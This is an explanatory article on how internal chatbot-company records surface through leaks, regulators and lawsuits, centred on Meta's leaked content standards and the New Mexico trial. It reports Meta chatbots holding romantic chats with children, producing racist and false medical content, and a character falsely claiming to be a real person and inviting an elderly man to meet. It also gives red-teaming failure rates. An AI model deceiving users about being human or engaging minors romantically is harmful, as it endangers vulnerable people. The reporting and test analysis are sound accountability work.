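# Leaked chatbot policies and internal documents in lawsuits over chatbot harm

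## How do a chatbot company's internal documents become public?

Internal documents from chatbot companies become public through leaks, employees who talk to reporters, government demands and lawsuits. Records from Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI made public since 2024 include rules for what a chatbot may say, safety-test results, and emails in which staff argued about launches and safeguards. Families and state governments accuse the companies of contributing to suicides, sexualised chats with minors, delusions and violence. MLex (2026) reported at least 20 wrongful-death suits against AI companies by June 2026.

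Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where it has offered an assistant called Meta AI and chatbots that play characters. Character.AI, a service from the start-up Character Technologies, lets users create their own chatbot characters (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. A companion chatbot plays a character and is built for continuing personal conversation. The term describes Character.AI's main product and some of Meta's chatbots. It fits ChatGPT less well, though US regulators included OpenAI when they began studying companion chatbots in 2025.

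The companies wrote very little of this material for outsiders. How a record became public affects how much of it people can read and how far they should trust it.

### Leaks, unnamed sources and regulators

A leak is the quickest way for an internal document to become public. Someone with access gives the document to a reporter, who asks the company about it and then publishes a story. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story carried by Global News, revealed Meta's content standards, its internal rules on which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Without such confirmation, readers have only the newsroom's word that a document is real. No judge limits what a leaker can take, so a reporter may see a whole document, but the public may get only the passages the reporter quotes.

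Reporters often have to rely on a conversation with an employee instead of a document, and the employee would lose their job if named. The reporter usually knows who the source is and what they had access to. Readers do not, so they cannot tell whether the source attended a meeting or heard about it secondhand.

Regulators can demand records. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can order companies to answer questions for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. These are called 6(b) orders, after the section of the FTC Act that allows them. In September 2025, the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to send them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025).

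The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to return a report sworn to by a company official, covering the period since January 2022. The agency's questions are similar to those that plaintiffs, the people or governments that sue, ask in court. The FTC asked how each company decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations with minors, which safeguards the company considered before launch, why it rejected any of them, and who approved each release. The FTC also asked for every internal rule on chatbot content, whatever its date, and for the company's public claims about risks and suitable ages.

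The FTC may well end up with the fullest collection of records on companion chatbots outside the companies, but little of it is likely to reach the public in its original form. The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission that the company had marked confidential. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex in June 2026 that data was already arriving and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years.

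In an enforcement investigation, by contrast, the FTC can later use the documents it collects in a lawsuit. Under FTC guidance, the company would still get notice and a chance to ask for a court order protecting its papers. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another AI developer. The subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, a scope well beyond companion chatbots.

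### One email's way from a server to a news story

Lawsuits are slower than leaks but can expose material that no insider would think to leak. The plaintiff starts a suit by filing a complaint, which describes what the company allegedly did. Later, in a stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath.

In a hypothetical case, a tester at a companion-chatbot company emails a product manager in March. She writes that the bot carried on a romance after she told it she was 14, and that the launch should wait. Two days later, an engineer writes in a separate thread that a new filter now stops most such chats. The company launches the bot in April. A year later, the parents of a teenage user sue.

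Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must stop deleting records that might be relevant, so both emails should survive. The parents' lawyers cannot search the server themselves, so they send written requests, and the two sides negotiate whose mailboxes to search, for which dates and with which search terms. If the tester's mailbox is not on the list, her email may never be found. New Mexico's attorney general faced this kind of dispute after suing Meta in 2023 over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The state alleged that Meta had refused to produce its AI chatbot records in full, and Meta's lawyers replied that the records were irrelevant and outside an earlier court order, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. When the sides cannot agree, a judge decides what must be produced.

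If the search finds the tester's email, the company's lawyers read it before the other side does. They may withhold messages that seek or give legal advice, though they normally have to list what they withhold, and they may black out protected passages in the rest. They number every page and initially decide which pages to mark confidential under the protective order, a court order limiting who may see documents handed over in discovery. The parents' lawyers now have both emails but can't show either to a journalist. Most documents in most cases never become public. If the case settles, the protective order usually requires the lawyers to return or destroy their copies.

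An email reaches the court file only if one side finds it useful. The parents' lawyers may have hundreds of thousands of pages, and they pick the few dozen that help them. They attach the tester's email to a motion and leave out the engineer's, since they don't have to argue the company's side. The company can file the engineer's email itself, but that puts more of its own records before the court. Because of the protective order, the parents' lawyers file the tester's email under seal, which means the court keeps it from the public, or they file a public version with passages blacked out.

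The parents or a newspaper may then ask the judge to unseal the document. The company explains what harm publicity would do, and the judge decides, sometimes releasing the text with a junior employee's name blacked out. A reporter finds the tester's email on the court's docket, quotes one sentence and calls the company for comment. The story doesn't mention the engineer's filter, because the engineer's email is still under the protective order. Unsealing can also make users' messages public. In December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of a mass shooter's ChatGPT conversations in suits against OpenAI, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

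In New Mexico, a state filing with Meta employees' emails and messages, which the state had obtained in discovery, became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters covered it the next day in a story that DZRH News ran as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". That charge has some basis, since plaintiffs' lawyers do select documents, but outsiders have a hard time judging it without the rest of the file. Meta has the file, so it is best placed to point to any omitted document that would support its charge.

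If the parties don't settle, the email can become a trial exhibit, and the tester and the manager can testify to explain it. Jurors heard the New Mexico case from 9 February to 25 March 2026, and the public could watch. But the coverage described in Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) left out anything argued outside the jury's presence, which is usually where lawyers contest whether jurors may see a document.

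Bankruptcy cases also produce public documents. Character Technologies sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) directs readers to a website with the motions and orders in the case. The papers the notice describes concern the sale of the company's assets, not how it tested its chatbots. Disney is the opening bidder for some of those assets.

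### Why it matters what a company knew

Plaintiffs seek internal records because several legal claims depend on what the company knew. One is failure to warn, which falls under product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. A maker generally has to warn users about dangers it knew of or should have known of. Without internal records, expert witnesses can argue at length about what a competent company would have discovered. The tester's email makes that argument unnecessary because it shows that the company knew of the danger by that day in March.

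A negligence claim depends partly on whether the company took reasonable care against a risk it could foresee. The tester's email helps the parents show that the risk was foreseeable. The engineer's email helps the company show that it took care, which is why its absence from the filing matters. The parents must also prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm to their child. This is the hardest part of such cases, and a message from before the launch is rarely relevant to it. The plaintiffs must also prove causation in three suits against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in San Francisco and announced in October. The suits allege that the company's negligence led to a 15-year-old's death and to mental-health harms.

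Punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, require proof of more than carelessness. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong, knew of it in advance or approved it. The tester's email is therefore not enough. The parents also need the message that passed her warning to someone with the power to stop the launch, so their lawyers press hard for executives' emails.

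A consumer-protection claim, often brought by a state, accuses a company of misleading the public or trading unfairly. The plaintiff compares the company's internal documents with its safety assurances, which are public statements that the product is safe or that the company follows a particular safety practice. The Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins* reports that Donald Migliori, a lawyer for New Mexico, promised jurors this comparison in the state's opening statement. Meta answered that it had repeatedly warned users that harmful content got past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," its lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

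The jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. That is $5,000 per violation, the maximum under the Act, which allows such penalties only for willful violations. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram as social networks far more than chatbots, but it shows how a state can build a case by comparing a company's internal records with its public statements. A state bringing this kind of claim also generally avoids disputes over causation, because it does not have to prove that a statement injured any particular person. A group of state attorneys general took the same approach to OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety, Curi reported.

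### Four grades of evidence

News coverage of these cases often puts four kinds of evidence into a single paragraph, and they do not deserve equal trust.

A document is authenticated if the company has confirmed it or handed it over from its own files, or if a court has accepted it as genuine. Authentication proves that somebody wrote the words, but not that they are true. In one message from the January 2026 filing, a Meta employee wrote that the leaders of the company's generative-AI group had resisted parental controls, "stating Mark decision". The message is good evidence of what that employee had heard, but weaker evidence of what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had decided, because it is secondhand and the documents the state cited included nothing that Zuckerberg wrote.

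Witnesses who give sworn testimony risk prosecution for lying. The other side's lawyers can also challenge their account in court or in a deposition, which is pre-trial questioning under oath. Witnesses can explain what an ambiguous email meant and who was in the room. But they also forget things, and some may be biased because they still work for the company or left it angry. The reports that companies must file with the FTC are also sworn, but opposing lawyers can't question the official who signs them.

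The reliability of an unnamed source's claims depends on how well the reporter checked them, which readers cannot see. Official confirmation may cover only part of the story. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but declined to comment further, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. Claims about the length and contents of the October subpoenas still depend on the one person who spoke to Curi.

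An allegation in a complaint is a plaintiff's version of events, usually written before the company has answered. Lawyers need some basis for what they allege, but they do not yet have to prove it. A complaint can also contain stronger material, such as quotations from the company's own files. These are evidence of what its staff wrote, provided the lawyers copied them fairly. Weeks after New Mexico sued Meta, for example, newly public passages of the complaint revealed employee messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, as Ortutay described in *Court documents underscore Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram*. The lawyers' interpretation of those words remains an allegation until the company admits it or a court finds it proved, which may never happen if the parties settle first.

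## What did Meta's leaked chatbot rules allow?

Meta's content standards allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, write racist arguments on request and give false medical information. Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at Reuters, obtained the document and published two stories about it on 14 August 2025. One, which Global News carried, described the rules. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) covered the death of a man who had set out to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a woman.

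The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages and covers the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but Reuters quoted only a small part of it, and reporters tend to pick the passages most likely to alarm readers. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version.

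### How the rulebook worked

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. Staff and contractors read a prompt and one or more possible answers, then mark which answers are good, tolerable or unacceptable. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they favoured and less likely to produce those they rejected. Without shared standards, these reviewers would disagree about what counts as flirting or hate speech, so the company writes some for them to follow.

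The reporter Jeff Horwitz described how an entry in the rules works in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press. Each entry gives a sample prompt, an acceptable answer, and the reason it is acceptable. Some entries also give an unacceptable answer to show contractors the difference. When contractors review a real answer, they look for the nearest example and apply it.

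"Acceptable" here means the least that Meta would tolerate. The staff who wrote the standards noted that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Horwitz told Hendrix that the label covered answers that might be unfortunate but would not lead Meta to change the model. An entry shows that contractors were told to let the answer pass, so this part of the training would not make such answers rarer. It doesn't prove that Meta wanted its chatbots to give that answer, or that they often did.

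The software developer Simon Willison called the story "grim" and wrote that documents like this are some of the best available guides to how chatbots can be expected to behave (Willison, 2025). But Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged to Reuters that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently, so a chatbot might well have given answers that the standards prohibited.

### Romantic conversations with children

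One section of the rules covered users who describe themselves as children, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. It did not allow the chatbot to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay, according to a passage quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The rules also barred chatbots from describing children under 13 in terms indicating that they were sexually desirable.

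The rules allowed chatbots to compliment a child's attractiveness. In one sample exchange, the user said they were eight, and the answer marked acceptable praised the child's appearance. The document also classed sample lines of romantic roleplay with a minor as acceptable.

These limits would have been hard to apply. A contractor had to allow praise for a child's attractiveness but reject any suggestion that the child was desirable. The limit on calling a child desirable also applied only to children under 13. Meta offers its generative AI products to users aged 13 and over, so this limit did not cover the minors it knowingly served. The ban on describing sexual actions did cover them, but the passages that Reuters quoted include no rule against describing a 14-year-old as desirable.

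It makes sense that Meta's staff wrote an entry for an eight-year-old, since children lie about their age to get accounts. Meta could have told its chatbot to end such a conversation, or at least to change the subject, but the sample answer did neither.

### Race, false claims and medical advice

The standards banned hate speech, with an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", such as race, sex, religion and disability. Under the exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The standards still banned dehumanising language, according to eWeek.

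Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow the passage on race. She said a platform letting a user post something troubling is morally and technically different from a company's own system writing it, though the law on the second case is unsettled.

Meta's rules for chatbots were stricter than its rules for users in some cases and looser in others. Horwitz told Hendrix that a user could probably post a suggestive fan picture of a celebrity that Meta AI was forbidden to make. But Horwitz had no doubt that Meta would bar a human user from talking to a child the way its chatbots were allowed to.

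The rules allowed Meta AI to produce false content if it included a disclaimer. For example, it could write an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, a claim the document called "verifiably false", as long as it added that the information was untrue. Such a disclaimer protects the first reader but does little for anyone who later sees a copy with the disclaimer removed.

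The rules Meta's staff wrote barred the chatbot from giving definitive healthcare, legal or financial advice in language such as "I recommend", but allowed it to make plainly false statements about medicine. In Horwitz's example, a chatbot could tell someone that late-stage colon cancer is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document said this was allowed because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A chatbot could therefore break the rules by recommending a sound treatment too firmly, but not by making a false statement about cancer care that recommended nothing. Meta did place a general notice at the start of chats that information might be inaccurate.

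Horwitz also found no restriction in the rules on a chatbot telling users that it was a real person or proposing to meet them. The death he reported involved a chatbot that did both. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had had a stroke and become easily confused, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. The chatbot told him repeatedly that it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later.

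His family gave Reuters the transcript, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The chat showed a small "AI" label and a warning that messages might be inaccurate, but the first few replies pushed the warning off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots say they were real. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta characters and found that they still flirted, suggested meetings and claimed to be people.

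### Violent and sexualised images

The image entries show the rulebook's format most clearly because each begins with a specific request. The examples below come from the story Global News carried.

| The user's request | Acceptable response | Unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |
| A man disembowelling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | A picture of the attack itself |
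| Hurting an old man | A picture of violence, such as punches or kicks | A picture showing death or gore |
| The singer Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands | A picture of Swift holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
| Swift naked, or with exaggerated breasts | An outright refusal | The requested picture |

For violence, Meta set the limit at severe injury and gore. A chatbot could answer a violent request with a milder picture instead of refusing, and that picture could still show somebody being hurt. The entries on Swift were stricter, since no disclaimer would make the requested picture acceptable. They also gave contractors an example of a good deflection, the fish picture. It shows that Meta's staff knew how to write an entry that steers a chatbot away from a sexual request, which makes it harder to excuse the lack of steering in the sample exchange with an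 eight-year-old.

Meta had no comment on the examples involving race, the royal family, Swift or violence.

### Was it an error?

Meta's response focused on the entries about children. Stone told Reuters that these examples and notes were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies," that Meta had removed them, and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. The removal followed Reuters' questions earlier that month. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, including the rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

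Stone gave a fuller explanation to The Verge for its article *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*. He distinguished Meta's policies from hundreds of "examples, notes, and annotations" that he said showed teams working through hypothetical scenarios. He did not say who had added the notes on children or how long they had been in the document.

The word "error" could cover different events. Somebody might have added the passages after the approvals. The approvers might have signed a long document without reading every note in it. Or they might have read and accepted the passages, and the company changed its mind when a reporter called. The first two would be failures of process, while the third would be a decision that Meta came to regret.

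The approvals alone don't show which it was. Reuters described them as approvals of the whole document and did not report that any particular approver had read a particular entry. People in large organisations do sign long documents after reading only a summary. Horwitz told Hendrix that, according to Meta, senior policy staff had never really intended to authorise romantic chats with children. The quoted passages don't disprove that.

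The text of the entries suggests this was not a simple slip, however. The permission was stated as a general rule, and the examples followed that rule rather than contradicting it, as a stray example might. At least one example came with a written explanation of why the answer was acceptable. Somebody had also limited the permission by age and by type of description, so they had thought about romantic conversations with children and decided how far those conversations could go.

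Stone said the policies prohibited content that sexualises children and "sexualized role play between adults and minors". Neither description clearly covers a romantic but non-sexual conversation between a chatbot and a 15-year-old. Stone also said that chatbots were barred from such conversations with minors, but the policy language he offered was narrower.

Current and former employees who had worked on the products gave Horwitz a different explanation. They said the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two people told him that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. These accounts come from unnamed sources and concern companions in general, so they are better evidence of pressure on the rule-writers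 than of the reason for any one rule. Emails that emerged later in the New Mexico case are more direct evidence of what executives decided about minors.

Horwitz called the standards an operational document that Meta used to train the model. Even if a separate policy did forbid romantic chats with minors, a contractor following the standards would still have let them through. Meta's explanation that this was an "error" is believable as a claim about what senior staff noticed, but it is much weaker as an account of how a general rule, with its own limits and examples, got into an approved training manual.

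### The senators' questions

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation the day after the stories appeared. Members of both parties had expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *U.S. Senator Hawley launches probe into Meta AI policies* (2025). In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Hawley asked Zuckerberg for every draft, redline (a draft that shows each change) and final version of the standards by 19 September. A full set would probably show when the passages on children were added and whether the approvers signed before or after that, which is most of what outsiders need to judge the claim of error.

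Hawley also asked for a list of the products the standards governed, for safety reviews and incident reports involving minors, and for records of who decided to remove the passages, when and why. His inquiry also sought to find out whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards, so he requested drafts and talking points for the company's statements on child safety to users, app stores, the FTC and Congress.

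On 19 August ten senators, including Hawley, signed a U.S. Senate letter (2025) with 11 questions for Zuckerberg. They asked which people or teams had to approve the original policies for users under 18, what Meta had changed in 2025, and whether it would send the current rules. The senators noted that nobody outside the company could tell what the revisions involved or whether they covered violent and false content for children.

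In a letter of 8 September, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged Meta's explanation that the passages were errors. Markey (2025) called their inclusion "inexplicable" and said Meta had not revised them until Reuters made them public. Meta said it had acted slightly earlier, when Reuters sent its questions, but in both accounts it acted only after outside prompting. Markey again urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, as he had in 2023.

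Markey asked how staff added examples and who approved each one, which bears on Stone's distinction between policies and notes. He also asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation when a user said they were under 13, and whether Meta used the standards in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. If the testers measured answers against this document, a romantic reply to a child could have counted as a pass.

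Torney (2025), testifying for the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media at a Senate Judiciary hearing on 16 September, named Meta AI among chatbots that pose "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers. According to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*, Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, citing a technical issue, and then began handing over documents.

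The most detailed account of what followed comes from BABL AI, which sells AI audits, so it deserves some caution. In *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, published on the company's site, Werner (2025) wrote that the investigation was still active in November 2025 and that senators considered Meta's responses incomplete. Zuckerberg had declined to testify, and Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. Unlike a subpoena, a senator's letter does not by itself compel a company to produce anything.

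### New rules for teenagers

In late August 2025, before any of the senators' deadlines, Meta began retraining its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also cut teenagers off from user-made characters that might have such conversations. Meta called the new guardrails "an extra precaution", according to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*.

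The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that Meta considered these changes interim and that a spokesperson conceded its earlier approach to these subjects had been a mistake. Stone had blamed notes that departed from company policy, but this broader concession concerned how Meta had meant its chatbots to deal with teenagers. If it covers romance as well as self-harm, the two explanations are hard to reconcile.

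Business Insider soon obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors in a second leak and published an excerpt on child sexual exploitation, which Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarised. Contractors now had to treat romantic roleplay as unacceptable if the user was a minor, or if a user of any age asked the chatbot to play a minor. The guidelines also barred advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact, and any content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse.

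Fox News reported that the chatbots could still talk about abuse as a subject, for example by explaining in general terms how grooming works or discussing exploitation in an academic or preventive context. A blanket ban on the topic would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have turned away a child trying to describe what an adult had done. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against sexualised or romantic roleplay involving minors, and that the company had other guardrails. The addition of "romantic" is important because in August he had described the policies as prohibiting only sexualised content and roleplay.

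The newer guidelines reversed the old rule on romance with minors. One item still applied only to children under 13 and prohibited sexualising them "in any way", according to Fox News' summary. But the roleplay ban covered everyone under 18, which closed much of the gap the earlier standards had left for teenagers.

In October 2026, Meta began letting parents see the topics their children raise with Meta AI, but not the conversations themselves, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). A parent could learn that a child had been asking about relationships, but would not see how the chatbot replied. Outsiders still have to test the chatbots or obtain Meta's records to check whether the replies follow the new rules.

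## What do Meta's emails and test results in the New Mexico case show?

Emails and messages from early 2024 show that Meta's child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots, and that employees believed Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. The records became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta. At the later trial, an expert for the state presented results from Meta's red teaming, in which a chatbot product failed most of its tests. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but the case was much more about Facebook and Instagram than about chatbots.

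### How chatbots entered the case

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, before the company released its companion chatbots. His suit alleged that Meta's algorithms addicted children to social media and that its designs failed to protect them from predators. The state did not win the right to include chatbot records until a hearing on 7 November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had argued in October that the records were irrelevant and that the demand was "entirely infeasible", with two months left to gather facts and four months until trial.

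The state's filing became public less than twelve weeks after that hearing. In that time Meta had to find and hand over the records, and the state's lawyers had to read them and choose what to cite, so the emails in the filing are probably a small and uneven sample of what Meta's staff wrote. A message missing from the filing may never have existed, or the lawyers may not have found it in time.

Meta also asked the judge to keep references to chatbots out of the trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has defended Meta in the past, called this and some of its other requests "quite aggressive", according to Stanford Law School's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026). He added that it was hard to know from outside whether Meta had a specific reason for them. The state presented chatbot test results at the trial, so Meta did not get a complete ban.

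### The arguments of early 2024

Meta's staff argued over several separate questions: whether adults should be allowed to create a character under 18 and have a romance with it, whether teenagers should be allowed to have romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot, and whether parents should be able to turn the chatbots off. News coverage tended to merge these questions, although Zuckerberg reportedly took the safety staff's side on one of them.

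The earliest messages date from January 2024, around the time Meta released its companion chatbots, and concern adult users. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market a product that made under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Neither responded to Reuters, whose story DZRH News carried.

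In February an employee, whose name is blacked out, passed on Zuckerberg's views to colleagues. According to the message, he believed Meta should block companions from "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. He also reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis that adults should not be able to interact with "U18 [under-18] AIs for romance purposes".

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". The only example in the passages Reuters quoted is about adults, whom he wanted to allow "racier conversation on topics like sex". The summary is good evidence that he wanted looser rules for adults, but it is much less clear what he wanted to loosen for teenagers.

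By March, two employees were writing to each other about "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18. They also wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. One said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" (the company's generative-AI features), but that the leaders of the generative-AI group had refused, citing his decision.

An off switch for parents would have given families a choice they did not have, without restricting adults' conversations. The principles in the February summary therefore don't explain why Meta would refuse one. The company may have had other reasons, such as the engineering work involved or a wish to keep teenagers using the chatbots, but none appear in the messages that Reuters described.

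Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also objected in an email. He thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted a public backlash. Reuters gave no date for the email, so it is unclear whether Clegg was trying to influence the decisions of early 2024 or criticising them afterwards.

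### How much the emails show about Zuckerberg

New Mexico alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. But the state cited nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so everything in the documents about his views comes from other people.

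A meeting summary is stronger evidence than the message about parental controls, because staff usually write summaries for colleagues to act on and so have a reason to be accurate. The message's writer learned of Zuckerberg's decision through the leaders of another group, who had an interest in ending the argument. They may have reported him correctly or stretched a general remark about restrictions to cover a specific request.

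Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of choosing documents selectively, but argued that even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. Stone was right on both points. However, the direction on explicit conversations covered "at least younger teens", which left it unclear whether 16- and 17-year-olds were included, and it did not cover conversations that were romantic but not explicit.

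Other records suggest that Meta deliberately allowed romantic chats with minors. The March messages describe romance chatbots for under-18s, and the leaked rulebook allowed chatbots to be romantic with children but not to describe sexual actions to them. Together they make it less likely that the rulebook's permission was a drafting mistake. But they don't show that Zuckerberg or any other executive approved the rulebook's wording on children. A memo recording who rejected parental controls, and why, would be much better evidence than employees' messages about the decision.

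The direction Stone cited also doesn't seem to have worked. In April 2025, more than a year later, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual roleplay with users of any age. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The newspaper's findings suggest Meta either never turned Zuckerberg's reported instructions into working safeguards or built safeguards that users could easily get around.

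### Meta withdraws its characters from teenagers

In the week before the emails became public, Meta announced that it was blocking teenagers from all its AI characters. In August 2025 it had blocked them only from certain user-made characters. The company called the new block a pause "until the updated version is ready", and said that version would have better parental controls. Parents could already see whether their teenagers had chatted with AIs on Instagram, and in October 2025 Meta had announced that it would give parents more control over the characters.

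That announcement came about 19 months after the employee wrote that they had pushed for an off switch. Meta presented the pause as a continuation of its October plan, but the timing, about two weeks before opening statements, suggests that the trial may also have played a part. A company already building parental controls has an extra reason to hurry when a jury is about to hear about child safety.

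The withdrawal is weak evidence that Meta had been at fault earlier. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off fixing their products. The withdrawal does show that Meta could remove the characters for teenagers while it worked on controls. It could have done the same in 2024, though it would have lost teenage users for a time.

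### The red-teaming report

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified for the state as an expert witness and had access to the documents Meta had handed over. He presented a Meta red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. In the report, the tested product failed 66.8% of the time on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on a category combining sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

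A red-teaming failure rate is the share of attempts in which testers got a chatbot to break the rules. In Meta's tests on child sexual exploitation, 66.8% of attempts produced an answer that violated the company's policies. Testers write their prompts to provoke these failures, so the rate doesn't cover the far more common conversations in which someone asks for a recipe or help with homework.

How often the chatbot fails in ordinary use depends on how often people make requests like the testers'. Suppose that one conversation in 2,000 includes such a request, and that the chatbot fails 66.8% of the time when it does. About one conversation in 3,000 would then go wrong, or more than 300 a day on a service with a million daily conversations. We therefore can't tell from the 66.8% figure alone whether most children would meet harmful answers or only a few would.

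Real requests also differ from test prompts. A teenager thinking about suicide usually isn't trying to defeat a filter and may describe the problem plainly, which could make it easier for the chatbot to respond well. But the teenager may keep talking for much longer than a tester would. A failure rate also doesn't show how serious the failures were, because a slightly careless answer and a dangerous one count equally.

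The results also depend on which policies the testers applied. If they used the content standards in force at the time, which still allowed romantic conversations with children, the failure rate under Meta's newer rules would be higher.

Meta says these results are why it never launched the product. If that is true, no child used the chatbot that was tested, and the red team did its job. A company that tests thoroughly and cancels a bad product will still have alarming numbers in its files, which a company that barely tests would not. Juries and reporters who treat a high failure rate as proof of carelessness could therefore give companies a reason to test less.

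Meta's explanation is still only a statement by the company. Internal records of the launch decision could confirm it by showing who stopped the product and whether they cited the test results. To judge the chatbots that children did use, outsiders would need similar test reports for products Meta released, such as AI Studio, its tool for making personalised chatbots.

Early coverage missed the distinction. Axios first reported the results under the headline *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, which is preserved in a repost by Briefly. Axios wrote that Meta's chatbots "violate" the company's policies almost two-thirds of the time. Just after giving the failure rates, it noted that Meta had released AI Studio to the broader public in July 2024. A reader would naturally conclude that the failing product was already available to children.

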